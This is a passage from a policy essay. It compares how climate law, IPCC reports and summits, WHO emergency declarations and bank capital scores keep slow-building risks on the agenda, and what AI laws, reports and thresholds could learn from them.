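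Acceptance is an imperfect measure of the Committee's influence. A government can accept a recommendation and fail to carry it out, or accept one that matches what it already planned to do. Officials interviewed for *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023) said that advice in line with existing policy was the easiest to accept. Other advice was never formally accepted but gradually changed how officials thought about a problem. The 23 percent figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the Committee made a difference.

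The Committee's advice on the carbon budgets themselves has fared much better. Averchenkova and Fankhauser found that Parliament adopted the recommended headline level for each of the first five, though it left out some of the accompanying advice. The sixth and seventh also followed the Committee's recommendation. Ministers have thus regularly accepted totals for the distant future while declining advice about what to do now. Similarly, advice on cutting emissions did worse when it contained a target or delivery date and better when it covered several sectors at once. Interviewees explained that broad advice constrained the government less.

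### Why repeated advice does better

For adaptation, repetition was the only feature of a recommendation that predicted acceptance. Dudley and colleagues describe repeated recommendations as nearly five times more likely to succeed than new ones, but it was the odds of acceptance that were about 4.5 times as high, and the difference in probability is smaller. If a new recommendation had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, or odds of one to nine, a repeated one would have a chance of about 33 percent.

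The estimate comes from only 108 recommendations, and its margin of error ranges from about 1.4 to 14 times the odds. Repetition had no clear effect on advice about cutting emissions. The Committee may also have repeated the recommendations it thought it could win, which would explain part of their better record.

The interviews suggest three reasons why repeating either kind of advice could help. Evidence and outside support can build up between reports. A new minister may be more willing than the last one. And officials said that the roughly three months they had to respond was too short to work out what a new proposal would involve, so they often gave a cautious answer the first time and a better-informed one later. The timetable is partly to blame for this, since too tight a deadline can lead to a refusal that nobody has properly considered.

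Repeated advice can take years to work. Between 2011 and 2020 the Committee recommended action against overheating in buildings at least ten times, and each time the government rejected the advice or avoided a commitment. In 2021 ministers finally put a plan to reduce overheating into a national buildings strategy. People involved told Dudley that heatwaves, reports of deaths and growing evidence had helped. One interviewee thought the pressure from extreme weather lasted only "a month or so". The Committee's yearly advice had not been enough by itself, but it meant that officials had a proposal ready when the pressure came.

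### Targets without policies

A government can meet every date in the Act and still lack the policies to reach its targets. On the day of the June vote, the Climate Change Committee published its assessment of the 2030 target the UK has promised under the Paris Agreement (the global treaty under which governments submit national climate targets). The Committee found credible plans for only 44 percent of the emissions cuts still needed. It saw some risk in the plans for a further 15 percent, and the government's plan did not cover another 17 percent.

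The UK has met its first three carbon budgets and is on course for the fourth, but this does not show how much the Act contributed. Almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008 came from electricity generation, which other policies and changes in the energy market also affected. The second and third budgets were also easier to meet than the Committee wanted, because the government did not follow its advice to tighten them. The Committee finds progress too slow in cutting emissions from homes and cars, which requires millions of households to change their boilers or vehicles.

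By the national budget of October 2026, the UK had a new prime minister, chancellor and energy secretary, and the climate targets had to compete with more immediate demands. To pay for defence, the chancellor, John Healey, cut £1 billion from a programme to upgrade homes and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture projects. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) calculated that the home programme appeared to lose up to another £4.7 billion. If it lost that full amount, its total cut would be more than a third of the £15 billion that New Economy Brief's *A Luke-Warm Homes Plan* (2026) gives as its original size. Healey kept the climate targets and called the government "unshakably committed" to net zero.

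VoteClimate's *Budget 2026* (2026), an analysis by a campaign group, accused the government of indifference. It cited an estimate by the think tank Verdant that the measures would add 58.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2031–32. That averages roughly 11 million tonnes a year, or less than 3 percent of the UK's 2025 emissions. VoteClimate accepts that total emissions will still fall and that the carbon budgets have some slack. The cuts to home upgrades may matter more for the 2030s, because homes that miss an upgrade now will still need one later. The Climate Change Act does not require a chancellor to show that spending decisions are consistent with the carbon budgets, so a mismatch can grow until the Committee's next report.

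### Repeal and the power of unelected advisers

Parliament can also abolish the dates. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if the party won a majority at the next election, a plan that Ward (2025) criticised in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Repeal would need only a simple majority, but the vote in Parliament would be public, whereas a minister who dislikes an informal commitment can just stop mentioning it. The Act's most demanding dates are more than a decade away, so several future parliamentary majorities would have to agree to keep them.

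Some critics object on principle that the Act gives too much power to unelected advisers. Dudley found that worries about the balance of power between the Committee and the government were among the reasons the law gave the Committee a limited role. Ministers must respond to its reports but need not agree with them, and they turned down or avoided most of its recommendations between 2009 and 2020. That record makes it hard to argue that the Committee runs climate policy.

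The objection is stronger for the carbon budgets. Parliament has followed the Committee's headline figure every time, and once a budget is law, campaigners can take a government to court over its plan for meeting it. So a committee's number can bind ministers who had no part in choosing it. But elected politicians had to vote for the number, and a later Parliament can change the law. The usual reply to the critics is legally sound, though it understates how awkward it would be for a government to reject the Committee's figure in public.

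### An invented example of delay

A simple calculation shows how much a yearly duty might help. Suppose that 20 percent of a country's essential public services depend on a single AI supplier, that this share rises by 2 percentage points a year, and that a shock, such as a long outage, has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year. These numbers are invented. The country's government acts only after a shock. In a similar country, an independent body reviews the problem every year, and the government accepts its advice 23 percent of the time, the rate that Dudley and colleagues found for climate advice.

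The calculation assumes that the chance stays the same each year, whatever happened in earlier years. It also assumes that every shock and every acceptance leads to action that stops dependence from growing, and that the first opportunity to act comes at the end of the first year. The average wait is then one divided by the yearly chance of action. The reactive government waits 10 years on average, by which time 40 percent of services depend on the supplier. The government with a yearly review waits about 4.3 years on average, and dependence reaches about 29 percent.

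| What leads to action | Chance of action each year | Average wait | Chance of no action within 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A shock only | 10% | 10 years | 35% |
| A yearly review only | 23% | 4.3 years | 7% |
| A yearly review or a shock | 30.7% | 3.3 years | 3% |
| A yearly review, but only half of acceptances lead to action | 11.5% | 8.7 years | 29% |
| A yearly review, but only acceptance in full leads to action | 0.46% | 217 years | 95% |

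The third row is the most realistic comparison, because a government with a yearly review can still react to a shock. The last two rows show how much the review's usefulness depends on what "accepted" means. A yearly review on its own is faster than waiting for a shock only if more than about 43 percent of acceptances lead to effective action, and it is almost useless if partial acceptance achieves nothing.

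The assumption that each year's decision is independent of earlier ones is also doubtful. A minister who refuses because of cost this year will probably do so again next year, which would make long waits more common than the table suggests. In this model, a recommendation has only a 7 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, as the advice on overheating did. This hints at lasting resistance, though a few such runs would occur by chance among hundreds of recommendations. If repeating a recommendation improves its odds, long waits would be less common. The calculation also leaves out the cost of acting on wrong advice.

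### Fixed dates in AI law

Laws on AI contain plenty of dates, but most of them require someone to write a report and hardly any require someone else to answer it. The main set of dates in the EU AI Act is in Article 112. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees how they work, has to carry out several reviews:

- Every year, it considers whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses of AI.
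- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it considers whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision.
- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it reviews the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.

The high-risk list includes recruitment, student assessment and decisions about welfare benefits, where small errors can add up to serious harm over time, so the yearly review could identify some slow-building risks. But the Commission adds a use to the list because it threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 112 does not require the Commission to assess how much public services depend on a few AI providers, or whether professionals are losing skills. It does address energy consumption, which grows with use, by requiring the Commission to report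 by August 2028 on progress toward standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models.

The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments are represented. Neither has to respond. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and it decides whether they are. One advantage is that the body reviewing the law can also start the process of changing it, and can add certain high-risk uses itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. But no independent adviser is entitled to a reply, as the Climate Change Committee is. The European Parliament can ask for a proposal under the EU treaties, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. However, a majority of all Parliament's members must first agree to make the request, so the subject already needs to be on their agenda.

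California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places yearly duties on both companies and officials. The largest developers of frontier AI must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must report each year on serious safety incidents, and the attorney general must report each year on warnings from employees. The state's technology department must advise each year on whether the law's definitions are out of date. The legislature receives these reports, but the law does not require anyone to act on them or to explain a decision not to act.

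SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most slow-building risks, because it requires a single incident to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If hospital staff gradually lost a skill and more than 50 patients died over several years as a result, no single incident would meet the test. The yearly reports may still help track trends, since they would show a steady rise in safety incidents even if each one was minor.

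Two bills that US senators introduced in 2025 come closer to addressing slow-building risks. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on jobs lost or created because of AI, and the Department of Labor would publish the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The energy secretary would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and would update it annually. The dangers listed in the bill include the erosion of economic competition and of healthy labour markets. Neither bill would require Congress to respond to what it received, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

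| Law or bill | What has to happen regularly | Slow-building risks covered | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Act | Five-yearly budgets and yearly progress reports | Climate change | The government, in writing |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Reviews every year and every three or four years | Some, through the high-risk list and energy use | Nobody; the Commission decides whether to propose changes |
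| California's SB 53 | Yearly company reviews and state reports | Very few, except as trends in incidents | Nobody |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (bill) | Quarterly figures on jobs | Loss of work to AI | Nobody |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | A yearly update of the oversight plan | Some, including weaker competition | Nobody |

The duty to respond would be the easiest part of the Climate Change Act to copy. An AI law could ask an independent body to report every year on a short list of slow-building risks, such as dependence on a few providers and the weakening of human oversight. A named minister would then have to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give reasons. Carbon budgets would be harder to copy because dependence and lost skills can't be measured in a single unit, as emissions can. Setting targets twelve years ahead would also make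 little sense for a technology that changes so much in one or two. If ministers treated AI advice as they treated climate advice, they would refuse or sidestep about three-quarters of it. But they would have to do so in writing, and the body could make the same recommendations again a year later.

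## Recurring scientific reports and summits

A national law can require ministers to respond to a report, but no international body can require governments to do so. Countries have kept climate change on the international agenda by agreeing to scientific reports and meetings that recur whatever else is in the news. The arrangement has four parts: a lasting mandate to report, government approval of each report's summary, a meeting that has to receive the findings, and a date for the next round. AI governance now has versions of most of these parts, all created in 2023 or later.

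### How the climate cycle works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, traces its mandate to a December 1988 UN resolution, which asked for assessments of the size, timing and effects of climate change and of realistic responses. Over each cycle of several years, scientists write three main reports and then a synthesis. The main reports cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. The mandate has no end date, so nobody has to persuade governments again each cycle that climate change deserves a report.

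Government delegates go through each report's summary line by line with the scientists until they agree on the wording. According to the IPCC (2024), governments accept the long chapters behind it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing every line. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summary makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the content. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegates approved. However, one stubborn delegation can delay or soften a sentence.

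The reports inform the yearly UN climate conferences (COPs), which governments hold under a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, quote a draft rule that automatically puts any unfinished item on the next session's agenda. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, countries applied it to their work programme on cutting emissions, to guidance on national pledges and to how the conference makes decisions. All three subjects will return at COP32 without anyone having to campaign for them. The rule also makes postponement easy, since a government that dislikes an item only has to keep talking until time runs out.

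The Paris Agreement of 2015 adds a slower cycle, in which each country must submit a new climate pledge every five years. About two years before each round, governments complete a "global stocktake" of their collective progress. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and the second is due to end at COP33 in 2028. Scientific reports can influence what governments promise. Keating notes that analysts credit the IPCC reports of 2013 and 2014 with informing the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

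### News coverage and late pledges

Climate conferences generally attract more news coverage than scientific reports. A study of Australia, Germany and India, which the European Journalism Observatory summarised in *Climate Change Coverage*, found that UN climate summits strongly increased media attention in all three countries. IPCC reports did so only in Germany. In Australia and India, neither temperature trends nor storms and floods had a systematic effect on coverage.

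Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2025), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact*, compared how several kinds of events affected climate coverage in German newspapers between 1990 and 2021. UN conferences drew the most attention to climate change, ahead of protests, IPCC reports and extreme weather. Many articles about extreme weather didn't mention climate change. The conferences' effect also lasted longest, but only for weeks. Major international conferences also influenced how much the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, covered climate change between 1985 and 2013, so the effect does not seem to depend on a free press.

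News coverage is a loose guide to what governments are deciding, and their pledges are a more direct test. The latest round was due on 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties had submitted a pledge by then, rising to 64 by the end of September. After a leaders' summit in New York that month, submitted and announced pledges together covered about half of global emissions. Missing the February deadline carried no penalty, and some large emitters seem to have responded more to the summit, where their leaders had to speak in public. Still, the deadline gave campaigners and journalists a clear basis for calling a government late.

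### What officials can settle without leaders

At climate conferences, officials handle dozens of technical items that few outsiders notice, while the overall political statement usually needs ministers. At Antalya, countries failed to agree on such a statement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes how, at the end of the longest COP in history, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy group, blame the EU for insisting on language that many developing countries could not accept.

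Countries nevertheless agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to the conference presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries prepare for climate change. Carbon Brief describes some of the other outcomes as fairly limited or procedural. The yearly conference kept specialists working on the subject while their governments were deeply divided. Specialists can settle a fund's rules largely by themselves, but they cannot commit their countries to burning less oil and gas.

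### When governments cannot agree on the next date

Governments have failed since 2024 to agree on when the next IPCC reports will come out. They are split over whether all three main reports should be published in time for the 2028 stocktake. An October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth to end without a decision. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the assessments of climate impacts and emissions cuts after the stocktake.

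There are serious arguments for a slower timetable. Supporters say that developing countries need more time to review the reports. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the fast timetable leaves less than three years for the work, because the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025. Even the fast timetable would not fit the stocktake neatly, since both options that finish in 2028 would deliver only the first report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under the slowest option, the other two reports would appear in April and July 2029, in time to inform the pledges due in 2030 but too late for governments to use when taking stock of their progress.

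The IPCC also came close to starting 2027 without a budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the IPCC agreed one in an online session on 4 December 2026 and put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's work on physical science, said the organisation could continue its work, "but under very difficult conditions".

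The withdrawal of the United States added to the strain. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure, and that several countries and high-ranking delegates had missed that month's session in Bangkok. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in January and gave notice in February that it would also leave the 1992 convention. No other country has announced plans to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 because the treaty requires a year's notice, according to the United Nations' formal notification, *United States of America* (2026). Other countries have continued the reports and conferences, so one government cannot end the process by leaving. But the process has lost money and no longer requires climate pledges from one of the world's largest emitters.

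### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is one of AI's closest equivalents to an IPCC assessment. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Two short updates also came out in late 2025 because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly report. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, according to its announcement (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

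The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and much of its material on slow-building risks is in the last group. According to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the early evidence on jobs is mixed. Demand has fallen for easily replaced work such as writing and translation and has risen for skills that complement AI. Newer research finds no significant effect on overall employment, but possible effects on junior workers in exposed occupations such as software engineering. On human autonomy, the report warns that using AI may change how people practise and keep their skills.

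The first full edition also had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The second edition dropped it, although dependence on a few providers persisted. A recurring report can therefore neglect a slow-building risk when its editors narrow its scope. A fixed list of risks to revisit in every edition would help prevent this.

Governments nominate advisers to comment on drafts of the report but don't approve its summary line by line. This lets the report come out every year, much more often than the IPCC's assessments. But no government has formally accepted the wording, so a minister can set the findings aside more easily. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so ministers have nothing specific to accept or reject.

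### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both established in August 2025, are closer to the climate model. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, so its work has a guaranteed audience.

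The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. Governments therefore approve the people who write the report, whereas in the IPCC they approve the wording of the summary. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

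The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that its central difficulty is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Some findings concern slow-building risks. For example, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew a political conclusion at the launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" in remarks published by the United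 Nations (2026).

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva a few days later. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, so most delegations must have come without a minister. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. Like the climate conferences, the meeting involved many officials and fewer leaders.

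According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four specifically concerns lost skills, weakening oversight or dependence on a few providers. This partly reflects what governments wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with little computing power or expertise may reasonably see falling further behind the leading countries as the more urgent slow-building risk.

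The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, ahead of a UN review in September. This gives officials a text to produce and a deadline. However, participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. If governments don't renew that mandate, the panel could keep writing reports that no Dialogue has to receive.

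### From AI safety to AI impact

Governments began the separate series of AI summits to discuss safety, but the subject changed as the meetings moved between hosts.

| Summit | Emphasis of the main declaration | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU |
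| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth and social benefits | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, leaders made safety one of three linked goals. The Week (2026) says that Paris, like these earlier summits, emphasised frontier risks, but the Paris declaration gave them much less space, and the United States and the UK declined to sign it. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that Delhi was the first summit in the Global South, which helps to explain its focus on access and development. The Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", though it discusses security. It uses the word "voluntary"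 ten times. The United States, the UK and China all endorsed it.

The new emphasis had mixed results for slow-building risks. Bletchley had concentrated on what the most powerful models might do, while the Paris declaration raised jobs, energy use and market concentration. Delhi also covered retraining workers and AI's growing demand for energy. But the Delhi declaration treats these subjects mainly as opportunities for cooperation and has no provision for measuring whether the problems are getting worse. It also sets no date for another summit. Switzerland plans to host one in 2027, but each summit still depends on a government volunteering.

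### Whether meetings replace action

A summit declaration can take the place of a decision, because it gives a leader an easy way to show concern and may reduce the pressure to do anything difficult. Critics can point to the climate conferences. After 31 of them, global emissions are well above their level in 1992, when governments adopted the UN climate convention. This record shows that a subject can stay on the international agenda for decades while the problem grows. It does not prove that the conferences displaced action, because emissions might have grown even faster without them.

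Supporters of the meetings reply that they preserve shared facts and working contacts, which governments can use when they are ready to act. The evidence for shared facts is fairly good. The IPCC's findings informed the temperature goal that governments agreed on in Paris, and scientific reports may be influencing AI policy in a similar way. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the safety reports' three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They also said that the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. These accounts are secondhand and anonymous, but they concern specific laws that anyone can check. The value of contacts is harder to show, since nobody can easily trace a later agreement to a conversation at one of the meetings.

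This reply defends the reports better than it defends the summits. Officials in Beijing or Sacramento can use a good classification of risks whether or not their leaders meet. A leaders' meeting is more useful when it gives someone a task and a deadline, as the Paris Agreement does with its pledges, even if many arrive late. The Delhi declaration assigns no tasks and sets no deadlines. Even a well-run summit may not break the deadlock when governments disagree on the substance, as they did over fossil fuels in Antalya.

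Two modest changes would make the existing meetings more useful for slow-building AI risks. Governments could use the September 2027 review to extend the Dialogue so that it lasts at least as long as the panel. They could also give the panel a short list of these risks to report on every year, as a national AI law could do for an independent adviser.

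## Indicators and thresholds that turn a trend into an event

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a review or an action when a risk reaches a certain level. A yearly report or a summit, by contrast, takes place on schedule even if nothing has changed since the last one. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses triggers to raise the alarm over disease outbreaks, and bank supervisors use one to decide which banks must hold extra capital. AI companies and the EU now have triggers too, though most are designed to detect sudden dangers.

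### The parts of a trigger

A town might close its riverside road whenever the river rises above three metres. The water's height is the indicator, and three metres is the threshold. A technician reads the gauge, the town's road manager has to act on the reading, and the required response is to close the road. The arrangement needs all five parts. If nobody had to act on the readings, they would only be a record of the river's height.

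Triggers suit leaders who respond only to events, because a threshold is crossed on a particular day. Journalists can report the crossing, and opponents can ask the minister what she plans to do. Thresholds can also be agreed in advance, as when a town decides what river level is too high while the river is low and nobody is losing business. But crossing a threshold is less dramatic than an earthquake and may create little public pressure, so the requirement to respond has to make up for that.

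### How WHO declares a health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government decides whether it must notify WHO of an outbreak, and WHO's director-general then decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC).

*Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?* lists four questions that officials answer to decide whether to notify WHO of an event. Is its effect on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. It must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza, but officials have to use judgement for everything else. In Britain, they make an initial assessment together with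 government disease experts, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

The director-general has even more discretion. The Regulations define an emergency as an "extraordinary event" that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. They set no threshold for the number of cases or deaths. The director-general normally consults a committee of outside experts before deciding, and can then issue nonbinding recommendations to governments.

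The system can move quickly. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* records that the first declaration, for H1N1 influenza, came on 25 April 2009, the day the committee met. The declaration for Ebola in 2014 took much longer. Guinea's health ministry asked for help with an unknown disease on 13 March, and a laboratory in Lyon identified it as Ebola eight days later, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 20 weeks after the identification, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

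WHO may have been slow to respond to Ebola in 2014 partly because of its earlier alarm over H1N1, which turned out milder than many had feared and led critics to accuse the director-general, Margaret Chan, of alarmism. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, drew on internal WHO documents and interviews and found another cause. By 2014, WHO's systems for sorting threats treated Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as an emerging global threat, so it got less attention just as it was crossing borders. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that the criteria for declaring an international emergency were at fault because they gave too little weight to whether a country needed outside help.

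### Covid and the louder alarm

The committee on Covid-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 without recommending that an emergency be declared, then met again on 30 January and recommended it. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) gives a member's account of both meetings. Governments lost more time after the declaration than in the week before it, though critics have focused on that week. On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, the director-general called Covid-19 a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations. According to *To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025), a review committee later found that most countries substantially stepped up their response only then.

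National laws may be one reason. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024) found that only 16 percent of the countries mentioned the international emergency in their legislation, while 37.5 percent mentioned a pandemic. But the word "pandemic" may have mattered less than the timing suggests, because Italy had already locked down by 11 March and its hospitals featured heavily in the news.

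In 2024, governments added a higher level of alert to the international system for declaring health emergencies. The new "pandemic emergency" is for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Governments rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency. Zhang and Guo defend the choice, arguing that an early alert would not raise money, since even full emergencies have failed to get vaccines to poorer countries fairly. If they are right, this is discouraging for slow-building risks, which need an early alert.

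The new rules had their first serious test in May 2026. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola, on 15 May. Within two days the director-general had declared an emergency, though he decided that it was not a pandemic emergency. WHO (2026) noted that no director-general had ever declared an emergency before convening the committee.

Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, compare the Ebola outbreak with a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship at about the same time. The ship had 11 cases and three deaths. The Ebola outbreak had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, so a simple threshold for confirmed cases would have ranked it lower. But there were also 246 suspected cases, the virus had reached Uganda's capital, and no vaccine was known to work against it. Recognising Ebola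 as the more dangerous outbreak took judgement. Craig and colleagues add that politics and the memory of Ebola in West Africa also influence decisions about declaring an emergency.

A fast alarm was not enough to stop the disease. The virus had probably spread for weeks before anyone identified it, and armed conflict made the response harder. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths.

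### A score that makes banks hold more capital

Bank supervisors leave much less to judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, devised a score for how much damage a large bank's failure would do to the world's financial system. The score has five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. In each category, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of very large banks. The average of the five shares, in hundredths of a percentage point, is the bank's score.

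Suppose a bank's shares are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 4 percent. The average is 2.4 percent, so the bank scores 240. A score of 130 puts a bank on the list of globally important banks and requires extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are). At 230 the requirement rises to 1.5 percent. If this bank has risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it needs an extra €7.5 billion of capital to absorb losses. The highest band requires 3.5 percent, and the Basel Committee left it empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

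Banks on the list also face closer supervision and must plan for their own failure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, publishes the list every November, and a bank that moves up has a little over a year to meet the higher requirement. The requirement rises without anyone having to convince a finance minister that the bank has become more dangerous. Some discretion remains, since supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off and each country has to write the rules into its own law.

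The extra capital makes failure less likely but can't rule it out. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023. Banks also have an incentive to look smaller on the day supervisors measure them. Researchers found that some cut back certain activities at the end of the year and expanded them again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead for most of the figures.

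A less obvious weakness is that the score measures each bank's share of the total. If every large bank doubles in size and complexity, all the scores stay the same, although the whole system may have become more fragile. The score is therefore poor at detecting a change that affects all banks, though it is good for finding the most important ones. A trigger for slow-building AI risks would also need an absolute measure.

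### When to leave room for judgement

| | Health emergency | Bank score |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Seriousness and spread of an outbreak | Five measures of a bank's importance |
| Threshold | A definition in words | A score of 130 |
| Who measures | Governments and WHO | Banks report figures and supervisors calculate the score |
| Who must act | WHO's director-general | National supervisors |
| Response | Recommendations | Extra capital and closer supervision |
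| Main weakness | Hesitation, and governments that don't respond | Banks can adjust their figures, and a general drift goes unseen |

An automatic trigger is hard to ignore and protects officials from blame, since they only applied a rule. It needs a number that people trust and a response that does limited harm when the number is wrong. Requiring banks to hold extra capital meets these conditions fairly well, because it costs them money but they can keep operating. Declaring a health emergency can deter travel and trade, and new diseases differ too much for a formula. Discretion makes more sense there, but it puts a lot of pressure on the one person who decides.

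Automatic triggers and human judgment can be combined. Crossing a threshold can automatically start a review, while a person decides what to do and has to explain the decision in public. This is probably the better approach for AI, since the measurements are new and a mistaken restriction could do serious harm.

### The thresholds that AI already has

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations to train it. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold.

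This threshold is attractive mainly because the amount of computation is easy to estimate before a model is finished. But it is a poor guide to how a society uses the model. A hospital may depend heavily on a model below the threshold, while a model far above it may have hardly any users. Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a smaller model using other criteria, including its reach, for which the benchmark is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting users comes closer to measuring dependence, but it doesn't show how easily they could leave.

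Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. If a model could give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, the company promises stronger safeguards before releasing it. Companies write these thresholds, mostly run the tests themselves and decide what to do about the results. They have also revised the thresholds often:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection.
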